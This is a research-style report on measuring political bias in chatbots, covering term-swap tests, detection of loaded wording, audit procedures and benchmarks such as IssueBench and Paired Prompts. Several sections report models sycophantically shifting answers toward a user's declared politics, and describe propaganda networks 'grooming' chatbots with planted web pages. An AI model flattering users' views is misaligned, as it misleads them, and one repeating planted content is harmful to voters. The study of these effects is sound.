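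A reversal occurs when changing only the contested terms in a question moves a model's answer to the other side of the neutral midpoint. Open-weight models reversed in 16.9 percent of question pairs, and closed models in 4.2 percent. GPT-6 Luna accounted for most of the closed models' reversals. It reversed in 20.9 percent of its multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9 percent.

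The reversal rate also depends on the grader. With the median of three graders, 9.8 percent of the open-weight models' free-text pairs reversed. With a single grader, the rate ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent for the open-weight models and from 0.6 to 11.3 percent for the closed models. A pair reverses when its two answers fall on opposite sides of neutral, so a grader that rarely gives a neutral score will produce more reversals. The average shifts depend much less on the grader, and using one grader instead of three changed them by at most 0.33 points.

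Three members of the team also scored 200 free-text answers by hand, all from open-weight models, and their median scores correlated with the graders' at 0.85. The graders agreed with each other much less about the closed models' answers. Pairs of graders chose the same side in only 40 to 58 percent of cases, so the free-text evidence is weakest for these models, which people use most.

### Why immigration moved so little

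The size of the shift from swapping terms depended more on topic than on country. Averaged over all ten models and both formats, it was 1.10 points for Gaza and 1.01 for gun control, but only 0.28 for immigration, the smallest of the ten topics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the terms in some pairs differ more in meaning than those in others. "Special military operation" is the Kremlin's official name for the war in Ukraine, and few people outside Russia use it innocently. "Unprovoked" also makes a claim about who started the war, so a model whose answer favours aid after an "unprovoked invasion" may be responding to that claim rather than to a label. "Undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" are closer in meaning, and many people use either without much thought.

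Another possibility is that models have a firmer position on immigration. A model that gives the same one-sided answer to both versions of a question scores zero, so a small shift doesn't show that its position is neutral. POLI-SHIFT also scores stance rather than vocabulary, so a model could repeat "Kiev regime" in every answer and still show no shift if it supported the aid each time.

The study does not identify what in training causes the shifts. Web pages that say "Kiev regime" mostly oppose aid to Ukraine, so a model may have learned in pretraining that the phrase and the opinion go together. Raters may also have preferred answers that agreed with their own views. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run the test on the same model after each stage of its training.

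### When users state their politics

A user's biography can state outright the politics that a contested term only hints at. In POLI-SHIFT, the gap between answers to self-described liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for the Chinese model Qwen 3.6. Race, gender, age and education made much less difference, so the models were mostly responding to declared politics rather than guessing them from demographics. Some models also refused one group more often than the other. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave no usable rating for 25.5 percent of questions from conservatives and 16.2 percent of those from liberals.

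Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found much larger shifts. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 questions from a set of Pew Research Center surveys on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. The models answered more like Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions when they had no information about the user. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised it by only 10 to 17 points. On a finer measure of how close the answers were to each party's, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

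Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that the models already assume a left-leaning user. When asked which answer the user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75 percent of the time if the user gave no introduction, 87 percent if the user claimed to be progressive and 19 percent if the user claimed to be conservative. When asked to describe the user who gave no introduction, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. This is suggestive, but Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a model's account of its user may not be what drives its answers. The models also had little room to move further left, and they might have read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative.

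A Brazilian study found the same pattern outside the English-speaking world. Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, gave 21 models 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. They told each model that the user was left-wing, told it that the user was right-wing, or said nothing about the user's politics. All 21 moved towards the user's stated politics, and most went from a left-leaning position to a right-leaning one when told the user was right-wing. A model's size did not predict how far it moved. The shifts were largest on the economy and public security and smallest on corruption and democratic institutions, perhaps because developers train models to be more careful about threats to democracy. Language models, including at least two of the 21 tested, wrote the statements, and Soares and colleagues concede that the left-wing and right-wing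 statements may not be equally easy to agree with.

All three studies found that models move towards the politics a user declares, but their results differ on which users get the larger adjustment. Most models in the Brazil study moved further for right-wing users, as Törnberg and Schimmel's did. In POLI-SHIFT's biography test, six of the eight models moved further for liberals, measured from their answers to a politically neutral user. The choice of questions could explain the difference, because Törnberg and Schimmel picked the most partisan questions, on which the models started close to the Democrats' answers.

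Few people tell a chatbot which party they support, but their tone may still reveal their politics. OpenAI has found more bias in answers to emotionally charged prompts than in answers to neutral ones. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations could also infer a user's politics over time, but POLI-SHIFT tested only single questions.

### When the wording comes from the web

When a chatbot searches the web, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the system adds text from some of them to the model's input. This requires no training, so a page published in the morning can affect answers that afternoon. In a 2026 Pew survey, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users said they searched for information with them (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

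*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an investigation for the American broadcaster NPR, found that ChatGPT was citing sites with campaign material made to look like journalism in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited at least one of the sites in 19 answers about competitive House races, about half of those in the test. Ten of the sites each promoted one Democrat, and they belonged to a group of 37 that mostly favoured Democrats. NPR could not find out who ran them.

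One of NPR's questions was which candidates in a Michigan district "care about affordability". ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, crediting him with the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. He may have had the most detailed plan, but "affordability" had been a Democratic campaign theme since 2025, and a site that covers one candidate in his campaign's language closely matches a question that uses the same language. The answer also looks better supported than it is, because readers see a citation to what appears to be a local newspaper.

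A citation doesn't prove that the wording came from the cited page. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI-written search summaries, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

Broader tests of election answers find high failure rates but give little evidence about slant. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". An answer with a poor source counts towards that figure even if it is neutral. Nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error.

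### Did Russia's Pravda network plant chatbot answers?

The best-known claim of deliberate planting concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false stories in 33 percent of their answers to relevant questions. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network had about 150 sites and republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The low readership led the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, to suspect that the intended audience was chatbots.

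Researchers call this LLM grooming, which means publishing text in the hope that language models will train on it or find it in a search. State-media phrases in Chinese have reached models through pretraining data, and TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network's sites from their model's training data. But removing a site from training data doesn't stop a chatbot from finding it in a search.

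A later audit found a much smaller effect. In April 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 questions about Kremlin claims, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. Sites in the Pravda network were cited in 34 answers, but only four of those used the site to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which is false balance because the claims were false.

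All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions, such as ones about particular biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and none in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers conclude that the cause is mostly data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

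NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends leading questions as a test of situations where the stakes are highest. It also says that later tests give different results because chatbots start citing debunks once these are published, whereas NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading. This is a fair point about new claims, but the false stories in the Pravda audit went back to April 2022. A better defence might be that the audit drew attention to those stories and gave developers a month to respond before the other researchers ran their test.

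Grooming and data voids partly overlap as explanations, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids whether or not it aims at them. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, also notes that propaganda works particularly well where reliable information is scarce. But the April audit shows that the volume of articles alone didn't get the network into answers on subjects that other outlets had covered.

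A newer test suggests that the problem persists but is smaller than NewsGuard's first figure implied. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each story they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots clearly debunked the story about three-quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI-written summaries above search results did worse than both. This test was stricter than the April audit, because an answer had to challenge the false story at the start to count as a debunk.

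NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. But when asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published it, and questioned it only in the sixth paragraph. Specific events like these are easier to check than POLI-SHIFT's premises about immigration and wages, so NPR's good results probably don't apply to ordinary political arguments.

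### A term as a search query

A campaigner can also create a data void by inventing a term. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, who popularised the idea of data voids, gave the example of "crisis actor", a phrase conspiracy theorists used for people they claimed were pretending to be victims of mass shootings. When the phrase reached the news and people searched for it, most of what they found came from its promoters. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a similar process in Russian campaigns, in which fringe sites repeat specific terms until chatbots come across them and summarise the false story.

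An honest slogan can work the same way. People who want to keep the estate tax rarely call it a "death tax" except to object to the term, so a search for "death tax" will tend to favour pages by those who want to repeal it. A chatbot writes its own search query and could use the neutral name or search for both. None of these studies compared the pages that chatbots find for each name.

The closest evidence comes from *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation. The study examined how chatbots bring up Russian state media in answers. According to *Wired*, the chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources for just over 10 percent of neutral questions about the war in Ukraine, and for about a quarter of questions that demanded support for an existing opinion. The slant of a question can therefore affect which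 sources a chatbot uses, although the slanted questions also asked for one-sided evidence and did not just use one side's language.

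## How can slanted wording be detected in a text or a dataset?

POLI-SHIFT uses pairs of terms that were already known to be contested. An auditor checking 10,000 reference answers has no such list, and is most likely to miss the terms that they consider ordinary English. The auditor can count the phrases that each party uses, train a classifier on edits that people made for neutrality, swap terms to see whether a score changes, or ask a language model to mark loaded words. All four work on training text, reference answers and a finished model's output.

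### Counting each party's phrases

The best-known way to find partisan phrases comes from Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, who wanted to measure the slant of American newspapers. They counted the two- and three-word phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record and scored how unevenly the parties used each one. Suppose party A uses a phrase *a* times out of n_A, party B uses it *b* times out of n_B, and N is n_A + n_B. The score is Pearson's chi-squared:

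χ² = N × (a × n_B − b × n_A)² / (n_A × n_B × (a + b) × (N − a − b))

The formula in the article leaves out the first N, which doesn't affect the ranking because N is the same for every phrase of a given length. With invented counts of 30 uses in 10,000 by one party and 3 in 10,000 by the other, χ² is about 22.1. If both parties used a phrase at the same rate, chance would push the score above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. Testing 100,000 such phrases would still produce about 5,000 false alarms, so the score is better for ranking phrases than for deciding whether any one phrase is partisan. Gentzkow and Shapiro dropped phrases that were very rare or very common in newspapers, then kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length.

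Chi-squared doesn't show which party favours a phrase, or by how much. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, recommend the log-odds ratio, divided by its standard error to give a z-score:

δ = ln(a / (n_A − a)) − ln(b / (n_B − b))

z = δ / √(1/a + 1/b)

For the same counts, δ is ln(30/9,970) − ln(3/9,997), or about 2.3. The standard error is √(1/30 + 1/3), or about 0.61, so z is about 3.8. A positive score means party A favours the phrase, and a score above 1.96 or below −1.96 meets the same 5 percent threshold.

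The formula fails when one party never uses a word, because the ratio is then infinite. Monroe and colleagues solve this by adding α_w imaginary uses of the word to both *a* and *b*, in proportion to how common the word is in a larger collection of text. They also add α_0 words to each party's total. Scores based on little evidence then move towards zero. The next table uses an imaginary sample of 5,000 words, containing "the" 285 times, the contested phrase 5 times and an obscure word 0.5 times.

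| Word or phrase | Party A, uses in 10,000 | Party B, uses in 10,000 | Difference | Log-odds ratio before smoothing | χ² | z after smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "the" | 600 | 540 | 60 | 0.11 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Contested phrase | 30 | 3 | 27 | 2.31 | 22.1 | 3.8 |
| Obscure word | 3 | 0 | 3 | Infinite | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Ranking words by the difference in how often two groups use them can put "the" first, while ranking them by the unsmoothed ratio can put an obscure word first. Monroe and colleagues found both problems in Senate speeches about abortion. The odds of a Republican saying "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the ratio for "April" was higher, at 7.4. Deleting common words beforehand is a poor fix because it also removes "her", which has political content in that debate.

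### What a partisan phrase list contains

Gentzkow and Shapiro's list of partisan phrases includes "death tax", "illegal aliens" and "tax relief" on the Republican side and "estate tax" and "tax breaks" on the Democratic side. It also includes "natural gas", "Rosa Parks" and "Grand Ole Opry". These last three are partisan only because one party talked about the subject more. Comparing speeches on a single topic, as Monroe and colleagues did, removes much of this effect of topic.

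An even simpler method for rival labels is to count only those two labels. In 2005, congressional Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. When speakers used either name, the odds that they chose "death tax" were about 44 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats. This ratio doesn't depend on which party talked more about tax.

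A term can be partisan and still be accurate. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded one newspaper, the *Chicago Defender*, because its slant score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. The *Defender* is a Black newspaper, and a large share of its matches were for "African American", a phrase that strongly predicts liberal views in Congress. An auditor who deleted every phrase on a list of partisan terms like this one would delete the ordinary name of an ethnic group.

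Phrase lists also transfer badly to other kinds of text. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) built a list from congressional speeches of 2015 and 2016. It predicted the ideology of members of Congress well, with a correlation of 0.85, but the correlation fell to 0.225 on 250 passages of television news rated by three trained assistants. A later method, which estimates how well a listener could guess a speaker's party from the words, reached 0.82 on the same passages. Chatbot answers resemble congressional speeches even less than television news does, so a low score from a congressional list is weak evidence that a set of answers is neutral.

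A list of partisan phrases drawn from recorded speeches misses any slogan that spread later, and a word's party association can change. "Iraq" was a fairly neutral word in Senate defence debates before September 2001. It then became associated with Republicans, and Democrats took it up as the war went badly. Counting phrases also doesn't distinguish quotation from endorsement, so an answer explaining why Democrats dislike the name "death tax" scores as Republican. Nor does it detect arguments that the writer left out.

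In countries with many parties, an auditor can easily adapt the smoothed formula by comparing each party with all the others pooled. It is harder to account for the fact that several parties may share a word but disagree about the policy. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) describes a word-count model that assigned social democrats' speeches to right-wing parties if they mentioned immigration, even favorably. In such cases, grouping speeches by their position on the issue would probably work better than grouping them by party.

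### Learning from Wikipedia's neutrality edits

Wikipedia requires editors to write from a "neutral point of view", and editors who reword a sentence for that reason often say so in a comment. *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) collected such edits from articles with neutrality disputes. In a sample of 100 edits, 38 replaced a one-sided term. One changed "pro-life law" to "anti-abortion law", and another changed "liberated" to "captured" in a sentence about Israeli forces taking eastern Jerusalem. Another 43 changed how certain a claim sounded, for example by replacing "claimed" with "stated".

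Recasens and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to find the word that the editor had changed. It used each word, its neighbours, and lists of hedges, emotional words and verbs that imply a claim is true. Its top-ranked word was correct 34 percent of the time, and the correct word was among its top three 59 percent of the time. Untrained people chose correctly about 37 percent of the time with one guess.

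Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, repeated this with far more data, about 180,000 sentences paired with their edited versions. Their detector used BERT, an early language model that represents each word in its context. It picked the right word 76 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the 2013 method and 54 percent for crowdworkers.

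These figures come from an easier task than an auditor's. Each test sentence contained exactly one word that an editor had changed, and the detector only had to find it. Most sentences in a set of reference answers contain no such word. In *Towards Detection of Subjective Bias using Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Pant (2020) trained BERT-based models to classify whole sentences, which is closer to what an audit needs.

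A more basic problem is that the classifier learns whatever the editors considered neutral. The edit from "pro-life" to "anti-abortion" trains it to treat the first term as slanted and the second as neutral. Many opponents of abortion would say that the edit replaced their name for themselves with their critics' name for them. The training labels can therefore contain contested language, which the detector will then classify as neutral in every text it checks.

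The training data leaves out corrections of omissions because Pryzant and colleagues discarded every revision that changed more than one sentence, and Recasens and colleagues kept only changes of five words or fewer. If an editor fixed a one-sided article by adding a paragraph for the other side, that edit appears in neither dataset. The detectors also can't determine whether a presupposition is true. As Pryzant and colleagues acknowledge, "revealed" is a fair verb if it introduces a fact. However, the method doesn't need two parties to compare, and it finds words like "claimed" that phrase counts tend to miss because all parties use them.

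General-purpose language models have since replaced these classifiers, although the first attempts were poor. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) tested how well GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium could tell whether Wikipedia edits broke the site's neutrality rule. The best prompt reached 64 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. ChatGPT 3.5 flagged bias too often, and Mistral-Medium flagged it too rarely.

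### The swap test

An auditor who suspects a particular term can copy an answer containing "undocumented migrants" and change only that phrase to "illegal immigrants". The auditor then gives both versions to the annotators, grader or reward model being examined and calculates the difference between the scores. The same test works for political parties, by swapping "Democratic" and "Republican" in a sentence about an invented senator.

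For a reward model trained on pairs of answers, the gap reflects how often raters preferred one wording. The 60 percent preference in the earlier example gives a gap of 0.41. The auditor should also swap some words with no political meaning, such as "car" and "automobile". If those swaps move the score by 0.3, a political gap of 0.41 is much weaker evidence of slant.

Swapping a term in the question is trickier because a reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same question. Adding 5 points to every answer to one question would leave its training loss unchanged, so its scores for answers to different questions have no common scale. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* when they swapped words for race and gender. Skywork, a commonly used reward model, scored the same answer higher when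 the question mentioned a white or male person. To solve this, they scored both answers under the same question, after changing the demographic words in one answer to fit that question.

The method also applies to politics. Suppose a model answers one question about repealing the "estate tax" and another about repealing the "death tax". The auditor changes the tax's name in the second answer to match the first question, then scores both answers under that question. Any remaining gap between the scores reflects a difference between the answers. Repeating the comparison under the second question shows whether the result depends on which name the question uses.

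Some pairs should get different scores. Demir and colleagues labelled about 2,500 pairs of questions by whether the demographic detail mattered to a correct answer, and political pairs need the same kind of labelling. "Republicans campaigned to repeal the estate tax" is true, and swapping the party makes it false, so a reward model should score the swapped version lower. Swapping a word inside a quotation misquotes the speaker. Rival terms can also differ in meaning, as they do in some of POLI-SHIFT's pairs.

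The test covers only the terms that somebody thought to swap, so it misses new slogans. It also can't detect an omitted argument, because there is no wording to swap. A gap of zero doesn't show that a dataset is neutral, either. A reward model could give the same score to answers with "undocumented" and answers with "illegal" even if every reference answer in the dataset uses "undocumented".

If six parties each use their own term, there are 15 pairs of terms to test. Comparing each term with one neutral description, such as "people living in the country without legal permission", reduces the number of comparisons to six.

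### Asking a language model to mark loaded terms

A grader reads words in context, so it can in principle do things that counting words can't, such as tell a quotation from the writer's own voice, recognise a slogan that isn't on any list, and judge text from a country with six parties. There is good evidence that graders can judge slant in long passages, but weaker evidence that they can judge it in single words.

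Dutta and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each of their television passages, about 800 words long, from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative). Its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the assistants' scores, and were about as close to them as the assistants' scores were to one another. Four newer models, from xAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, matched the assistants about as well. GPT-4o's results were the same for passages from after its training data ended, so it hadn't simply memorised each programme's political leaning.

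A grader can have a high correlation and still be slanted, because placing every passage ten points too far to the left would not change the correlation. The five models differed in political orientation, roughly in the directions that earlier studies had reported. Such a slant hardly matters for ranking television stations, but an auditor checking whether a dataset is neutral needs the midpoint to be right.

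In the same experiment, GPT-4o also had to say whether each passage contained particular features, including inflammatory language and blame directed at either party. Depending on the feature, it missed 18 to 39 percent of the passages that people had marked, and 11 to 21 percent of the passages it marked were false alarms. People disagreed with one another about as much, so the errors are partly due to the difficulty of the task. Marking individual contested terms is probably harder still, because a term like "undocumented" is much less conspicuous than an insult.

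Other studies show errors that depend on the subject. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared how people and models labelled the ideology of news articles. On the partisan topics where every set of labels showed a link between an article's sentiment and its perceived ideology, the link ran in the same direction. In election coverage, labels from two models working from instructions alone showed a link that was not significant in the human labels. This link also disappeared when a model was first trained on human labels. The two models may have been reacting to words that often appear in election stories.

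A German example shows how this can distort a comparison between parties. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), four versions of a language-model annotator labelled TikTok comments as anti-immigrant or not. All four labelled a higher share of comments anti-immigrant on videos from the centre-right CDU/CSU (25 to 38 percent) than on those from any other major party, including the far-right AfD. Crowdworkers found roughly the same rate for every party. A plausible cause of the difference is that CDU/CSU videos often concern migration policy, so the comments mention migration whichever side they take. Splitting the question into two simpler ones lowered the models' rates by 7 to 10 percentage points but did not change the order of the parties.

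*Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) found that the articles Qwen and Mistral models preferred often differed from those they judged least biased, while Command R+ mostly preferred the ones it judged least biased. Asking a model grader which of two answers is better is therefore a poor substitute for asking it about the wording.

Good instructions can reduce some of these errors. They should require the grader to quote the exact words it flags, name who would object to them, and suggest a description both sides could accept. The grader should also state whether the answer uses the term itself or attributes it to someone. These requirements make mistakes easy to spot and stop the grader from flagging "African American" merely because one party uses it more. The grading prompt in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) also includes a left-leaning and a right-leaning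 answer to the same question, which gives the grader fixed points for comparison. These examples help it detect omissions too, since an argument in one of them may be missing from the answer being graded.

The swap test can show whether the grader itself treats one side's term as neutral. If a grader flags "illegal immigrants" in an answer but passes the same answer with "undocumented migrants", it has the slant the auditor is looking for.

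### Auditing a set of reference answers

Nobody has published a standard procedure for detecting slanted wording, but the existing techniques cover enough of one another's gaps that they could be combined into one. A developer with 10,000 reference answers, for example, could use such a procedure to check whether contested terms have slanted them.

1. **Find the political answers by topic.** Searching for "undocumented" would miss every answer that says "illegal". Have a model sort the answers by subject, and keep a record of which annotator or model wrote each one.

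2. **Build a list of terms for each topic.** Run the smoothed log-odds on recent speeches and campaign material from each side, one topic at a time. People from each side should then strike out accurate terms and add slogans that are too new to show up in the counts. As a check on the method, run it on a subject with no politics in it. Monroe and colleagues tried one of their models on senators' speeches congratulating sports teams, and it found almost nothing partisan.

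3. **Count the terms in the answers.** Count those in the answer's own voice separately from those in quotations or attributed to someone, and break the totals down by writer, in case one annotator's habit accounts for most of them. An even split between rival labels is no sign of success, because each answer still uses one side's word. Where a neutral description exists, the count to aim for in the answer's own voice is zero for both labels.

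4. **Have graders look for what the list missed.** Use at least two, from different developers, and run the swap test on each of them first. Expect many false alarms. If 200 of the 10,000 answers contain a loaded term, and a grader catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the rest, it will flag 670 answers, of which 490 are fine.

5. **Measure the graders' errors separately for each side.** *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends checking the errors within each category on a sample that people have labelled, and not relying on average accuracy. Suppose a grader finds 45 of 50 loaded terms from the right and 25 of 50 from the left. It has found 70 percent overall, which sounds acceptable, but a dataset with equal numbers of both would appear to lean right by almost two to one. The sample has to include answers that no grader flagged. If reviewers from both sides read 300 of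 those, chosen at random, and find no loaded terms, the true rate among unflagged answers is probably below 1 percent.

6. **Check for missing arguments.** Ask people on each side to list their main arguments on each topic, then record which of these the answers mention. An argument missing from one short answer may mean nothing, but if all 30 answers on a topic leave out the same side's main argument, the dataset is slanted even if every word in it is neutral.

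7. **Swap the terms that remain and score the answers again.** If the developer's reward model prefers one side's term, correcting the reference answers won't be enough, because later training can bring the term back.

8. **Test the trained model.** Ask it questions that contain no contested terms and count the terms in its replies, using the same list. Then repeat the test on a copy trained without the political answers. If the term is just as common in that copy's replies, the model probably learned it from pretraining text or from the other reference answers.

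## How is political bias in answers measured, and do the measures agree?

An answer can avoid every contested term and still support one side. Most tests of political bias therefore score something broader than word choice, such as the options a model picks on a questionnaire, the side it takes in an essay, or how slanted readers find its answers. The tests often disagree. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers in one test and the most neutral in another.

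### Questionnaires

The Political Compass Test is a website with 62 statements about politics and society. Visitors answer each with one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", none of them neutral. The website then places them on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from authoritarian to libertarian. Researchers can put the same statements to a model in minutes. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used the test to track how chatbots had changed along with politics in Washington.

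In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that part of the result comes from the test's format. Chatbots often reply that they have no opinion, so researchers usually add an instruction that forces them to pick an option. The models' answers changed when the team removed or reworded this instruction, slightly rephrased the statements, or let the models reply in their own words. A chatbot's place on the compass mainly describes how it behaves when it has to pick an option, which few users ask it to do.

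*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* combines three questionnaires with three measures of free text: how closely a model's vocabulary matches each party's in Congress, which side its policy recommendations support, and how warmly it describes 290 public figures. Chatbots leaned left on the questionnaires and all three free-text measures. Pretrained models, whose answers are often incoherent, scored near the centre on the questionnaires but slightly left of it in free text. A weakness of the vocabulary measure is that Democratic phrases like "domestic violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones like "fiscal year".

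Voting-advice questionnaires are better suited to a particular election because they cover current proposals and include the parties' own answers. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several popular models a questionnaire from the 2022 Danish election. The models came out at or left of the centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). But these questionnaires still require the model to pick an option.

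### Realistic writing tasks

Röttger and colleagues built a test called IssueBench around the writing tasks people often give chatbots. It has 3,916 templates based on real users' prompts, such as "write an essay about X", and researchers replace the X with political issues. A grader then gives each answer one of six labels: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against, or refusal.

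In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) used this method before Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election. They translated 77 of the templates and combined them with 107 proposals, most of which came from Swedish voting-advice questionnaires. Each prompt had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea, for a total of 148,302 prompts across six models. The next table covers only the neutral versions and shows the number of proposals on which at least half of a model's answers received the same label.

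| Model | Proposals with mostly neutral answers | Proposals with mostly "only in favour" answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |

The proposals came from both left and right, so a model's support for them doesn't show which way it leans. No model argued mostly against any of the 107 proposals, which is suspicious. Bruinsma and colleagues also scored each model's position on each proposal from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour). On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the country's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these point in opposite directions. The prompts may explain this. One example the study gives of a neutral request is to write an argumentative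 essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which sounds like a request for the case in favour. The right-hand column may therefore partly measure how readily a model argues for whatever proposal it receives.

Grok's positions are harder to explain in this way. On the third legal gender, 11 of its answers were only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, which gives a score of (2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74, or −0.46. It scored +1.92 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. It was also more willing than the others to support requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22, compared with −0.03). In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

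All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but the differences in distance between parties were not statistically significant for any model. The distance measure is also flawed because parties could only score −2, −1, +1 or +2 on a proposal. A model that scored zero on everything would therefore be closest to the party that gave the mildest answers, regardless of that party's politics. This matters most for GPT, which was often neutral. Its distances to the Social Democrats and the Center Party were practically identical.

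The grader was another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers set aside 540 answers for two people to label as a check, but published the study before the labeling was finished.

### Opposing requests in pairs

In a test called Paired Prompts, Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. One might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated version with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including essays, stories, jokes and requests for evidence. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges three things:

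- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether the answers acknowledge the other side, for example through caveats.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines either request.

In November 2025, the scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. The models ranked differently on the other criteria. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 percent of answers. Llama 4 was the least even-handed and refused most often (9 percent), but it acknowledged opposing views in 31 percent of answers, nearly as often as Grok 4. Acknowledging them more often is not always better, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case in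 it.

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. On even-handedness, it agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of the pairs they both graded and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent. Human graders agreed on only 85 percent in a similar exercise. But most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. Two graders that each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree on 82 percent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the human graders passed pairs at about that rate, they agreed only slightly more often than chance.

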